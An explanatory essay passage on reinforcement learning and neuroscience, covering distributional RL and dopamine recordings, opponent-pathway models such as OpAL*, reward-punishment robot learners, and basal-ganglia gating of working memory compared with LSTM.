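Earlier findings on distributional coding led Margarida Sousa, Joe Paton and colleagues at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon to ask whether dopamine neurons also distinguish when a reward will come (Champalimaud Foundation, 2025). Their model, which Sousa (2024) sets out in her thesis, learns the joint distribution of a reward's time and size. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025) reports on 43 identified dopamine neurons in six mice. The neurons differed in how steeply they discounted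 delay and how sensitive they were to reward size. From their responses to a cue, the researchers could decode a map of when rewards were likely to arrive and how large they would be.

A map like this could help an animal or agent whose needs change. In the cheese maze, an agent that learned with $\gamma = 0.9$ stores a value of 8.1 for going right. If it suddenly needs food sooner, it can't work out from 8.1 alone whether the cheese is still worth the walk. An agent that has learned "10 points on the third step" can recalculate the value with $\gamma = 0.4$, get 1.6, and take the crumb worth 2 instead. Sousa and colleagues found a benefit of this kind in simulated foraging. This could plausibly make agents more adaptable, but a simulation built to illustrate the model is an easier test than a standard benchmark.

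The striatum also seems to represent more than the average reward. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave mice smells that predicted nothing, exactly 4 microlitres of water, or an even chance of 2 or 6, which also averages 4. Two different smells predicted each outcome, so the researchers could separate the brain's response to the reward distribution from its response to a particular smell. They recorded 13,997 neurons in 12 mice. Population activity differed more between smells for fixed and variable rewards than between two smells that predicted the same thing. A decoder trained to distinguish one fixed-reward smell from one variable-reward smell could also distinguish the other pair better than chance.

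Lowet and colleagues then destroyed the dopamine inputs in some mice. This disrupted the representation of the distribution but left that of the average intact. Other experiments suggested that D1 neurons mainly represent the better possible outcomes and D2 neurons the worse ones, which fits dopamine's opposite effects on learning in the two types. The work was published in *Nature* in 2025.

This is the most direct evidence so far that the basal ganglia learn about the spread of rewards. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similarly diverse predictions in single neurons of the primate cortex. But Lowet and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have proposed other explanations for the dopamine results, and that some doubt the brain encodes a distribution of values at all. Their mice also licked as much for the fixed reward as for the variable one,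 so the experiment shows that information about the spread was present, but not that it helped the mice do anything.

### Why scores rose

Researchers usually convert Atari scores to a scale on which random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%. DQN, the deep-learning agent that C51 modified, had a median score of 79% across 57 games. C51 reached 178% in 2017, and the quantile method reached 211% later that year. Stronger agents beat these scores long ago, but these results made distributional RL popular. The reason for the improvement bears on whether the resemblance to the brain matters.

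In *Rainbow* (2018), Matteo Hessel and colleagues combined C51's method with five other improvements to DQN in a single agent, then removed each one in turn to measure its contribution. Without C51's distributional predictions, the agent did just as well for the first 40 million frames of play and then fell behind, mostly in games where it was already near or above human level. Two other components mattered more: prioritised replay and a method that uses several steps of reward in each target.

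*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) shows that the obvious explanation, that knowing the distribution helps the agent make better choices, can't be right in general. It compares two agents with identical experiences, one of which learns values while the other learns distributions. Suppose both agents store their predictions in a table, and each estimates an average of 5 for the red box. They open it, receive 10, and update with a learning rate of 0.1. The first agent raises its value to 5.5. The second moves a tenth of its probability to the outcome it saw, so its prediction changes from 50% each for 0 and 10 to 45% for 0 and 55% for 10. Its average is also 5.5.

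Lyle and colleagues proved that the two methods' averages stay equal in many cases, both with tables and when the prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features. Agents that choose the action with the highest average then make the same choices under either method, so the extra information can't improve their choices or make their estimates of the average less noisy. When the two methods did behave differently in these simple settings, the distributional one could do worse.

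The benefit must therefore come from how distributional predictions affect a neural network's training. Predicting many features of the future may force the network to build a better internal description of the screen, much as predicting several time horizons did for the hyperbolic agent. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues support this with a test on *Ms. Pac-Man*. They trained a conventional agent and a distributional one, froze both networks, and tried to reconstruct the screen from each network's final layer. The reconstructions from the distributional agent were substantially better.

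The loss function may also help. Ordinary TD agents treat value prediction as regression, in which the network outputs a number and training reduces its error. C51 treats it as classification, and neural networks are often easier to train as classifiers. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Jesse Farebrother and colleagues separated the effect of classification from that of predicting the spread of rewards. Their preferred method calculates an ordinary average target, distributes it over neighbouring categories in a narrow bell shape, and trains the network with cross-entropy.

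The difference from C51 is clearest in the corridor before the red box. If we ignore discounting, C51's target there is an even chance of 0 or 10. The newer method's target is a bell curve centred on 5, a total the agent never receives from the red box. The newer method does not carry the distribution of rewards back through the maze, yet it did better than C51 on Atari. When Farebrother and colleagues kept the categories but trained with squared error, most of the benefit disappeared. The classification loss therefore seems to account for much of C51's success.

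Classification doesn't explain everything, because the quantile method beat C51 without it, so learning a richer set of predictions probably helps too. But the role of classification weakens the argument from biology. The recordings support the idea that dopamine neurons predict a range of outcomes, whereas a large part of C51's advantage seems to come from a training technique with no known counterpart in those neurons.

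### Tests with noise and new levels

Ke Sun and colleagues directly tested robustness in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, first released in 2021. They added noise to what agents observed during training, random in some tests and designed to mislead the agent in others. On control tasks such as CartPole and Atari games such as *Breakout*, the distributional agents were generally less vulnerable to the noise than conventional ones.

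They attribute this to noise, which can cause very large corrections when a network learns with squared error. If a misleading observation makes a prediction wrong by 100 points, the correction to the network's output is 100 times as large as for an error of 1 point. With cross-entropy, the correction to each output is the difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. A few bad observations therefore do less damage to what the network has already learned.

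If this is right, engineers could get much of the protection without predicting a distribution. Farebrother and colleagues found that their classification method lost performance more slowly than regression did as they added random noise to rewards. A conventional agent can also limit the size of its corrections by using a loss that grows only linearly for large errors, as DQN does. To show that the distribution itself improves robustness, researchers would need to compare distributional agents with these alternatives at the same noise levels.

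Sun and colleagues' result also concerns agents that encounter noise while learning. That kind of robustness would help a robot whose camera is faulty during training. A robot trained with a clean camera that later gets dirty faces a different problem, and an agent can handle one of these problems well and the other badly.

The ProcGen evidence on generalisation is harder to interpret. When Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced the benchmark, they found that PPO, which has an ordinary critic, performed more consistently across the games than Rainbow. Rainbow had been outstanding on Atari but had no general advantage on games with varied levels. The comparison doesn't show that distributional predictions hurt, because the two agents differ in far more than the way they predict reward.

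Yiding Jiang, Zico Kolter and Roberta Raileanu got better results with a distributional agent in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They argued that agents fail on new levels partly because they have explored too little of the old ones. If an agent sticks to one good route through each training level, a new level may put it in an unfamiliar position that it could have encountered in training by exploring more. Their agent therefore favors actions whose estimated value is uncertain.

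To do this, the agent has to distinguish what it hasn't learned from randomness in the rewards. The red box's rewards stay surprising no matter how often the agent opens it, so an agent that treated every surprise as a sign that it had more to learn would keep opening it. Jiang and colleagues used quantile regression to represent this randomness, and disagreement between several predictors to measure how much the agent had left to learn. The agent did better on unseen ProcGen levels than earlier agents that learn action values. Distributional RL helps in this design, but the improvement depends on combining it with an estimate of uncertainty that C51 and the quantile method don't provide.

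Researchers have also used distributional methods to control physical machines. In 2020, engineers at Google and Loon, a company that flew balloons in the stratosphere, used quantile regression to train a balloon controller and tested it over the Pacific for 39 days. The controller could only partly observe the winds. *FastTD3* (2025), by Younggyo Seo and colleagues, uses a C51-style critic to train simulated humanoid robots in a few hours. Seo's team found that the distributional critic helped on most tasks, and they transferred some of the learned behaviour to a real robot. Both teams also varied the simulated conditions during training, a standard way to prepare a controller for the real world, so the systems' success outside the simulator can't be credited to the critic alone.

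### Choosing the safer reward

An agent that knows the spread of rewards can use it to avoid risk. Suppose the red box now pays 0 or 12, so its average is 6, and the blue box still pays 5. An ordinary agent opens the red box. A common risk-averse rule, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst share of outcomes. If the agent considers the worst 80%, out of every 100 tries it counts the 50 that pay 0 and 30 of the 50 that pay 12. The red box is then worth $(0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 12)/0.8 = 4.5$, and the agent opens the blue box.

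This rule has a precise connection with robustness, which Yinlam Chow and colleagues developed for RL in 2015. Averaging the worst 80% of outcomes gives the lowest average that an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to $1/0.8 = 1.25$. For the red box, the adversary would raise the chance of getting 0 from 50% to 62.5%, which leaves an average of $0.375 \times 12 = 4.5$. If the red box pays 12 only 30% of the time after training, its average falls to 3.6, while the cautious agent still gets 5.

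In exchange for this protection, the cautious agent earns 5 instead of 6 every time as long as the odds stay the same. If the red box improves, the agent loses even more by avoiding it. So when a risk-averse agent does better after a change, the result shows that caution suited that change. The robustness that Sun and colleagues measured is different, because their explanation doesn't depend on the agent preferring safer rewards.

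Lukas Schneider and colleagues applied the idea to four-legged robots in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They gave PPO a critic that predicts a distribution, and added a single setting that controls how cautious the agent is. Changing this setting altered how the robot moved, both in simulation and on a real robot, without the need to redesign the reward.

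Risk aversion can only respond to outcomes that the agent predicts. The imagined adversary makes known outcomes more likely, but it can't add an outcome that the agent gives no probability. If a robot never slipped during training, its critic may give slipping almost no probability, so even a very cautious setting won't slow the robot down on a newly polished floor.

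## Separate pathways for gains and losses

Engineers had to adjust the caution setting on Schneider and colleagues' robot by hand. In the basal ganglia, dopamine may make a similar adjustment automatically, since it excites the direct pathway and inhibits the indirect one. If the direct pathway stores reasons for an action and the indirect pathway stores reasons against it, the amount of dopamine at the moment of choice determines which have more influence.

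Anne Collins and Michael Frank turned this idea into an algorithm in 2014 and called it Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL). It is an actor–critic system with two actors instead of one. OpAL condenses earlier models of the basal ganglia circuit, so in this case the biology came first. Jaskir and Frank extended it to OpAL*, in which the agent sets its own dopamine level. They tested whether OpAL* learns better than conventional methods in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning* (2023).

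### Two actors and one error

After each action the critic computes an error $\delta$, the reward minus the reward it predicted for that action. Each action also has two weights. $G$, for "go", stands for the direct pathway, and $N$, for "no go", stands for the indirect pathway. The error changes the weights of the chosen action in opposite directions:

$$G \leftarrow G + \alpha G\delta \qquad N \leftarrow N - \alpha N\delta$$

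Suppose both weights start at 1, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the reward is 0.5 better than predicted. $G$ rises to 1.05 and $N$ falls to 0.95. If the next reward is also 0.5 better than predicted, $G$ rises by 0.0525 instead of 0.05, because each change is proportional to the current weight. Jaskir and Frank call this the Hebbian term. It models the striatum, where a connection changes more if the receiving neuron is more active.

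Because the effects of the errors compound, the two actors specialise. Suppose one action has produced an error of −0.5 five times and another has produced it ten times. Their $N$ weights are 1.276 and 1.629, a gap of 0.353, while their $G$ weights are 0.774 and 0.599, a gap of 0.175. The $N$ actor therefore distinguishes better between poor actions. If the errors had all been +0.5, the $G$ and $N$ weights would be swapped, and the $G$ actor would distinguish better between good actions. Without the Hebbian term, both actors would add up the same errors with opposite signs, and one of them would be redundant.

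### Dopamine at the moment of choice

The agent combines the two weights into a score for each action:

$$\text{Act} = \beta(1+\rho)G - \beta(1-\rho)N$$

Here $\rho$ is the dopamine level, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours the action with the higher score. Suppose a bold action has $G = 2$ and $N = 1.5$, a cautious one has $G = 1$ and $N = 0.6$, and $\beta = 1$. The learned weights are the same in every row of the table, but the preferred action changes.

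| ρ | Score of bold action | Score of cautious action | Chance of bold action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.4 | 30% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.2 | 74% |

Low dopamine also helps the agent choose between poor actions. With $\beta = 5$, the agent picks the better of the two disappointing actions above 85% of the time when only $G$ counts ($\rho = 1$), 93% when $G$ and $N$ count equally, and 97% when only $N$ counts ($\rho = -1$).

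In the original OpAL, $\rho$ was fixed for each simulated animal. OpAL* sets it from an estimate of the overall reward rate, which counts successes and failures regardless of which action produced them. If both counts start at 1, then after 6 rewards in 20 trials the estimate $\hat{p}$ is 7/22, or 0.32. The agent then sets

$$\rho = k(\hat{p} - 0.5)$$

but only if the estimate is more than one standard deviation away from 0.5. Otherwise $\rho$ stays at zero. Jaskir and Frank used $k = 20$ in their main simulations, which gives $\rho = -3.6$ in this example. Neither actor's influence can fall below zero, so $G$ drops out entirely and $N$ counts 4.6 times as much as it would at $\rho = 0$. With this $k$, any confident estimate below 0.45 or above 0.55 silences one of the actors, so the mechanism works more like a switch than a dial.

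### Weights that shrink to nothing

In 2019, Moritz Möller and Rafal Bogacz pointed out a drawback of compounding. Once the critic's predictions are accurate, positive and negative errors balance out, but the weights still shrink. An error of 0.5 followed by one of −0.5 multiplies both weights by $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$. After 1,000 such pairs, $G$ and $N$ have each fallen to about 8% of their original size, and the agent's preferences have weakened as a result.

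OpAL* has two repairs. It divides each error by the range of possible rewards, so that large rewards don't cause violent changes. It also lowers the actors' learning rate as the estimate of the overall reward rate becomes more certain:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{1 + 1/(T \times \text{variance})}$$

The variance is that of the estimate, and $T$ is a parameter, usually set to 10. With these changes, the weights kept the actions in the right order for 1,000 trials.

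The second repair makes the agent learn more slowly later. After 100 trials with a reward rate of 30%, the formula cuts the learning rate to about a fiftieth of its original value. Jaskir and Frank report that the agent can still adapt when rewards switch, but they acknowledge a trade-off between stability and flexibility, especially noticeable when rewards drift. An agent can also be certain of the overall reward rate but wrong about individual actions. If the best and worst actions swapped places, the overall rate might change little.

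### Rich and lean environments

Most of the tests were bandit tasks, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options that each give a reward with a fixed probability. In the rich environment, the best option gave a reward 80% of the time and every other option 70%. In the lean environment, the best option gave a reward 30% of the time and the others 20%. The tasks had two to six options, and each run lasted up to 1,000 trials.

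A lean environment is harder than a rich one for Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value for each action. Suppose all the values start at 0.5. In the lean environment, trying the best option lowers its value towards 0.3, so an option the agent has hardly tried looks better. The agent switches, that option's value falls too, and the agent keeps switching until it has sampled every option thoroughly. In the rich environment, trying the best option raises its value towards 0.8. The neglected options look worse than they are, but this does no harm. When Jaskir and Frank showed the agent the result of every option on every trial, this difference between the environments disappeared.

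They also tested two ablated versions of OpAL*. One, OpAL+, keeps $\rho$ at zero, and the other removes the Hebbian term. They compared the three models across 1,140 combinations of learning rates and $\beta$, with 1,000 simulations of each. On average, OpAL* chose the best option more often than either alternative in both environments, except in the lean task with two options, where the version without the Hebbian term had caught up by 1,000 trials. In lean environments, as the number of options rose from two to six, OpAL*'s percentage advantage roughly doubled over OpAL+ and tripled over the non-Hebbian version.

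The $p$-values for these comparisons are mostly below $10^{-13}$, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The tests measure the average difference over a grid of settings the researchers chose, and a finer grid would have made the $p$-values even smaller.

The Hebbian term seems to matter more than adaptive dopamine. With six options and 250 trials, the model without the Hebbian term, at its best settings, chose the best option about 60% of the time in the rich environment and 32% in the lean one. OpAL+, which has the Hebbian term and a fixed dopamine level, did about equally well in both. Adaptive dopamine improved performance further.

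Changing $\rho$ also makes the agent more decisive, which could have explained that improvement. Jaskir and Frank therefore built a version that raised the influence of both actors together as the agent became more confident. OpAL* did better than this version in the rich environment and learned faster in the lean one.

They also compared OpAL* with Q-learning and with a method called upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives rarely tried options a bonus. UCB chooses the option with the highest value of

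$$\text{average reward} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

where $t$ is the number of trials so far, $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried that option, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. The researchers searched 1,000 combinations of settings for Q-learning and 201 values of $c$, and used each method's best settings for each environment. OpAL* beat both methods with two rich options, and the advantage was particularly large with six lean ones. It also tended to do better across the whole range of settings, so it would need less careful tuning.

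UCB stores the exact average reward from each option, which OpAL* doesn't, but it keeps sampling inferior options to make its estimates precise. OpAL* only has to rank the options correctly. In one demonstration, several agents received an identical series of choices and results from a lean environment. The Q-learning values for the two options kept changing order, while OpAL*'s $N$ weights stayed in the right order after the first 50 trials.

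These results show that one design can suit both rich and lean environments without retuning. They don't show that a trained agent can cope when its environment changes, because each agent started afresh. The tests also favored the method, because the reward rates were always well above or below 0.5, the fixed boundary between rich and lean. Jaskir and Frank found that performance can suffer when the agent misjudges how rich its environment is.

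### Tasks with several steps

In a bandit task, the reward follows each choice immediately, so OpAL's critic can compare each reward with its prediction and ignore what comes next. In *Enhancing reinforcement learning models by including direct and indirect pathways improves performance* (2023), Blackwell and Doya found that ignoring what comes next is a serious limitation. Unless every step was rewarded, the original OpAL rule couldn't learn a choice task in which the agent had to go to a port, pick a side and return for its reward. Replacing OpAL's critic with a TD error didn't produce good performance either.

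Their own model, TD2Q, keeps two tables of action values, again called $G$ and $N$. Both learn from the same TD error with opposite signs, but without the Hebbian term. The tables would be mirror images of each other if they had the same learning rates and states, so TD2Q lets the rates and states differ. The model selects one action from each table, and a further step determines the final action if the two differ.

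Two of the tests changed the conditions after the agent, a simulated rodent, had learned a task. In the renewal test, the agent learned in one chamber to go left when it heard a tone. The researchers then moved it to a second chamber and withheld rewards until it stopped going left. When it returned to the first chamber, it started going left again, as real animals do. In the reversal test, the agent learned to go left for one tone and right for another, and then the researchers swapped the rule. The agent took 20 to 80 trials to adjust.

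A version with a single table did about as well on both tests. Renewal came from a different component, called state splitting. When the agent's surroundings don't match any stored state, it creates a new state and copies the values of the most similar one. The missing rewards in the second chamber therefore changed only the new copy, and the original memory survived. State splitting is useful for an agent that moves between environments, but it doesn't require two pathways.

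The second table helped on a harder task, in which the agent had to press a left lever twice and then a right lever twice with no cue except a record of its recent presses. The agent with two tables learned faster and came close to the best possible performance after about 400 trials, but by the end the difference in reward was not statistically significant ($p = 0.091$, with 15 runs of each version).

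### Learning what not to choose

In *Basal Ganglia-Inspired Functional Constraints Improve the Robustness of Q-value Estimates* (2017), Rice and Stocco tested a simpler form of opponency on a task that psychologists use with people. The agent first learns about three pairs of symbols, whose chances of success are 80% and 20%, 70% and 30%, and 60% and 40%. It then has to choose between symbols from the same six, paired in new combinations.

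A conventional agent learned to choose the best symbol about 90% of the time when there was little randomness in its choices. It was much worse at avoiding the worst symbol, never reaching 70%, because it soon stopped trying the bad symbols and so learned little about them. People are about equally good at choosing the best symbol and avoiding the worst.

Rice and Stocco added a "don't" action for each symbol. In a choice between A and B, "don't choose A" selects B. This made the agent equally good at choosing the best symbol and avoiding the worst, but barely changed its average accuracy. They then imitated dopamine's opposite effects on the two pathways, so that every increase in the value of A lowered the value of "don't choose A" by the same amount. This raised average accuracy, and the agent's performance held up much better when they made its choices more random.

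The new combinations are a modest test of generalisation, but the robustness is narrow because the noise was in the agent's own choices, not in its surroundings. The task's structure also helps, because the chances of reward in each training pair add up to 100%, so learning that one symbol is poor implies that the other is good. This need not hold in a lean environment, where both options can be poor.

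### Two pathways with different information

OpAL*, TD2Q and Rice and Stocco's agent give both pathways much the same description of the situation. Some evidence suggests that different cortical neurons supply the two pathways unevenly, so Morita, Shimomura and Kawaguchi (2023) examined what happens if the descriptions differ, in *Opponent Learning with Different Representations in the Cortico-Basal Ganglia Circuits*.

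Their agent searched a grid of 25 squares for a reward over nine phases of 500 steps each. In each phase, the reward was in one square 60% of the time and in one of eight others the remaining 40%. The agent averaged the values from two learning systems, each of which could learn faster from positive errors or from negative ones. Each system could describe a square either as a separate place or by the squares the agent was likely to visit next. With the second description, learning about one square also changes the values of all the squares that lead to it.

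In the main simulations, the agent collected the most rewards when the system that described squares by their likely next squares learned four times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones, and the system that treated squares separately learned four times as fast from negative errors. When both systems used the same description, it was unclear whether separate systems for gains and losses helped at all. In the other simulations, too, a second pathway that mirrors the first adds little. The grid task is also a better test of adaptability than a fixed bandit because the reward moved during learning, although the layout of the grid never changed.

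### Robots with a separate sense of pain

Robot designers have also separated gains from losses by giving the robot two signals, instead of one reward signal that trains two actors. One learner handles rewards, such as 5 for reaching a goal, and another handles punishments, such as −0.5 for a collision. Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour introduced this design in 2017 as MaxPain, drawing on evidence that the brain processes reward and punishment through partly separate pathways. In 2018, Jiexin Wang, Elfwing and Eiji Uchibe added neural networks to create Deep MaxPain.

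The pain learner in MaxPain predicts what would happen if the agent sought out punishment, which lets the agent detect danger from further away. Suppose a robot can move to a spot beside a wall, and hitting the wall gives a reward of $-0.5$. An ordinary learner values this move as if the robot will then turn away from the wall, so it gives the move no penalty. The pain learner values it as if the robot will then hit the wall. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and counting only the first collision, the move gets a value of $0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.45$. The robot avoids actions with bad pain values, so it stays some distance from the walls.

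In these designs the two learners influence the robot's behaviour together but mostly learn separately. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, connected them more closely in a system called klDMP. Each learner's policy becomes the starting point for the other's. For the reward learner, the chance of an action is

$$\pi^+(a) \propto \pi_{\text{avoid}}(a)\,\exp\bigl(\eta\,Q^+(a)\bigr)$$

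where $Q^+$ is the predicted reward, $\pi_{\text{avoid}}$ is the policy for avoiding pain, and $\eta$ sets how much the reward counts. Suppose the pain-avoiding policy gives a short route past an obstacle a 20% chance and a longer, clear route 80%. If the predicted rewards favour the short route by a factor of 2, the new odds are $0.2 \times 2$ to 0.8, and the robot takes the short route a third of the time. Without the influence of the pain learner, it would take it two-thirds of the time.

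The connection needed two safeguards. In simple grid worlds, the two policies could become overconfident early in training, and the agent then took shortcuts without learning enough about collisions. Wang and Uchibe reduced this problem by blending each policy with random choice before passing it to the other learner. They also stored reward and punishment experiences separately. When the learners were closely connected and shared a single store, the agent often went back to dangerous shortcuts.

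The main test used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, in a U-shaped maze, a T-shaped maze and a maze with three rooms. The researchers trained each method five times and compared klDMP with DQN, soft Q-learning (SQL) and SoftDMP. SQL is a variant of DQN that averages over actions instead of always assuming the best one. SoftDMP is a 2024 version of Deep MaxPain with a similar modification.

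| Method | Learners | Paths to the goal | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | One | Longest | Most, especially with three rooms |
| SQL | One | Long and cautious | Far fewer than DQN |
| SoftDMP | Two | Efficient | Fell quickly at first, but varied more with three rooms |
| klDMP | Two, connected | About as efficient | More stable than softDMP |

All four methods learned to reach the goal, although klDMP was slightly slower than softDMP early in training. Wang and Uchibe therefore present klDMP's advantage as steadier learning and a better balance between speed and safety, a more modest claim than a large reduction in collisions.

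The comparison favours klDMP because the researchers chose two of its settings by trying a range of values in this study, whereas SQL and softDMP used the settings that had worked best in earlier work. klDMP's networks also have extra outputs for the policies. The robot started each run facing a random direction, but the researchers evaluated it in the same mazes it had trained in. The results are evidence of more consistent training, but they provide little evidence about how the robot would behave in an unfamiliar building.

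klDMP also does not guarantee safety, unlike methods that enforce a limit on collisions. The robot has to hit walls to learn to avoid them, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so with an expensive machine or near people.

### Fear as a brake on exploration

Animals can't afford to learn about every danger by trial and error. Pavlovian fear offers some protection, because an animal that has learned that a cue predicts pain tends to withdraw from it, even before it has worked out which action is best. Pranav Mahajan, Ben Seymour and colleagues modelled this in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making* (2025). Their agent has an ordinary system for learning which actions pay, and a separate fear system that learns from punishment and favours withdrawal. In simplified form, the score of an action is

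$$(1-\omega) \times \text{value} + \omega \times \text{fear response}$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength of the brake. Suppose approaching an unfamiliar object is worth 3 points on average, withdrawing is worth 2, and the fear response adds 2 to withdrawing and nothing to approaching. With $\omega = 0.1$, the scores are 2.7 for approaching and 2.0 for withdrawing, so the agent approaches. With $\omega = 0.5$, they are 1.5 and 2.0, so it withdraws. It then gives up a point every time, and never gets the experience that might show it the object was harmless.

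Simulated agents with a fixed brake suffered less punishment, but they learned less efficiently and earned less reward. Mahajan and colleagues found a better compromise with a brake that was strong when outcomes were uncertain and weakened as the agent learned. In a virtual-reality task with electric shocks, people choosing whether to approach or withdraw behaved more like the flexible model than the fixed one.

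This could make exploration safer for a robot, but the simulations were small, and the brake depends on learned fear. A cue that has never accompanied pain won't trigger it. A strong brake could also keep the robot from discovering that a once-dangerous area had become safe.

### Does the striatum learn this way?

Several experiments support the idea that the indirect pathway helps an animal weigh the drawbacks of its options. In 2016, Kelly Zalocusky and colleagues let rats choose between a small certain reward and a gamble with the same average payoff. Neurons with D2 receptors were more active after a gamble had failed, and stimulating them during the next choice made risk-seeking rats choose the certain reward more often. The stimulation made no difference to cautious rats. If the indirect pathway only suppressed movement, stimulating it should have stopped the rats from choosing at all.

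Jaskir and Frank reproduced the main pattern by lowering $\rho$, which reduced gambling mostly in simulated risk-seekers. A rival model, in which stimulation makes choices more random, predicted that cautious rats would gamble more. In people, levodopa, a drug that boosts dopamine, increased gambling when there was something to gain but not when there was something to lose. OpAL* can reproduce this too. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, are better at telling poor options apart when off their medication and better at telling good ones apart when on it. The two specialised actors predict this pattern, but it is weaker support because such findings helped motivate the original model. Lowet and colleagues' finding that D1 and D2 neurons represent better and worse outcomes also fits.

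These experiments mostly concern how an animal uses the two pathways to choose actions. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem with the usual account of how the pathways learn. In that account, when an animal chooses an action, the direct neurons that promote it and the indirect neurons that suppress the alternatives are active. A dip in dopamine then strengthens connections onto the active indirect neurons.

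Suppose an animal goes left and is disappointed. The active indirect neurons were the ones that suppressed going right. The dip in dopamine strengthens them, so the animal becomes more likely to go left again and repeat its mistake. The direct pathway may learn correctly, but Lindsey and colleagues found that this often isn't enough to compensate. Their simulated striatum learned a simple choice task when they rewarded correct actions, but failed when they only punished wrong ones.

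OpAL* avoids the problem because its program changes the $N$ weight of the chosen action and leaves the others alone. The brain would need some way to do the same. Lindsey and colleagues propose that after an animal has chosen, a copy of the command returns to the striatum and activates both the direct and the indirect neurons for that action. If $y_d$ and $y_i$ are the activities of those neurons, the choice depends on the difference between them, while learning depends on their sum:

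$$\Delta(y_d - y_i) \propto \delta\,(y_d + y_i)$$

If the activities are 1 and 0.6 and the copy adds 2 to each, the difference is still 0.4, so the choice doesn't change. The sum rises from 1.6 to 5.6, so the outcome changes the weights for the chosen action 3.5 times as much. With the copy added, the simulated striatum learned from punishment as well as reward.

The proposal also explains why direct and indirect neurons for the same action tend to be active together. Lindsey and colleagues found support for it in recordings of both types of neuron during spontaneous behaviour. Their objection therefore challenges the usual account of which neurons are active, but not opponent learning itself or the simulation results for OpAL*. The proposal offers little to engineers who use OpAL*, since their program already records which action it chose.

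## Controlling what enters working memory

OpAL* uses the direct and indirect pathways to compare actions. Years before OpAL, Michael Frank and Randall O'Reilly used the same two pathways in a model of working memory, the small store of information a person or machine keeps available during a task.

Gating is an agent's learned decision about whether to put a new item into working memory, keep what is already there, or use a stored item to guide its next action. Suppose an arrow at the entrance to a maze shows which way to turn for the cheese, but the fork is 20 steps away, along a corridor of posters that also have arrows on them. The agent has to store the first arrow, keep it in memory while it walks past the posters, and use it at the fork.

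Persistent activity alone won't do this. If a network's activity keeps 90% of its strength at each step, only 12% of the sign's trace remains at the fork, and every poster has left a fresher trace. Slower fading wouldn't help, because the posters' traces would last longer too.

Gating also differs from attention in the everyday sense, which selects what to process now. The agent might look closely at a poster to avoid walking into it but have no reason to remember it. At the fork, the agent can no longer see the sign, so it can't recover the information by attending to its surroundings.

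### Memory slots with separate gates

O'Reilly and Frank's *Making working memory work* (2006) presents a model called PBWM (prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia working memory). The model divides a simulated prefrontal cortex into memory slots called stripes, which correspond to patches of densely interconnected neurons that anatomists had found in the same region in macaques.

Each slot has its own loop through the basal ganglia. The slot takes in the current input when the loop's direct pathway is stronger, and keeps what it has when the indirect pathway is stronger. This is the standard circuit for releasing a movement, but here it releases a change to memory.

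At first the gates open and close more or less at random, and a dopamine-like signal trains them. If a slot happens to store something useful and the network then gets an unexpected reward, the signal strengthens the connections that opened the gate. PBWM is an actor–critic system in which the actor's choices are internal, as Barto had suggested they might be. Its critic learns which stored items tend to precede success, so storing one of them produces a burst of the dopamine-like signal before any reward arrives.

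Some evidence from humans supports the biological idea. In 2008, Fiona McNab and Torkel Klingberg scanned people who were preparing to ignore distracting items in a memory test. Those with more activity in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia tended to have larger working memories. But such a scan can't show whether each slot has its own gate. O'Reilly's textbook, Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, now describes a coarser kind of control than PBWM assumes, in which the thalamus has a very broad effect on the cortex and locks in goals that are spread over several prefrontal regions.

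### One sequence from the 1-2-AX task

O'Reilly and Frank tested PBWM on a task that needs separate gates. Digits and letters appear one at a time, and the network presses right for a target and left for everything else. The target is an X straight after an A if the last digit was 1, or a Y straight after a B if the last digit was 2. The table shows a network that has learned to keep the latest digit in one slot and the latest letter in another.

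| Symbol | Digit slot on arrival | Letter slot on arrival | Press | Change to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Empty | Left | Store 1 |
| B | 1 | Empty | Left | Store B |
| Y | 1 | B | Left | Replace B with Y |
| A | 1 | Y | Left | Replace Y with A |
| X | 1 | A | Right | Replace A with X |
| 2 | 1 | X | Left | Replace 1 with 2 |
| B | 2 | X | Left | Replace X with B |
| Y | 2 | B | Right | Replace B with Y |

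B followed by Y appears twice and requires a different response each time, so the network can't succeed by remembering only the last letter. A single gate for both slots would also fail, because storing the next letter would overwrite the digit.

PBWM learned the task, and *Making working memory work* reports that it compared favourably with standard networks trained by backpropagation, which computes how each weight contributed to an error. That was a good result for a model of the brain, but the task has only a handful of symbols, and learning it isn't evidence that the network would cope if the task changed.

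### Engineers already had gates

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997, nine years before PBWM, to fix a mathematical problem in recurrent networks. These networks learn by tracing each error back through earlier steps, and the error signal usually shrinks on the way. If every step multiplies the signal by 0.9, about 0.003% of it is left after 100 steps, which is too little for the network to learn that an input that early was important.

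LSTM protects the signal by carrying the contents of a memory cell forward unchanged unless a gate intervenes. In the form that engineers now use, the cell's content $c_t$ and output $h_t$ at step $t$ are

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

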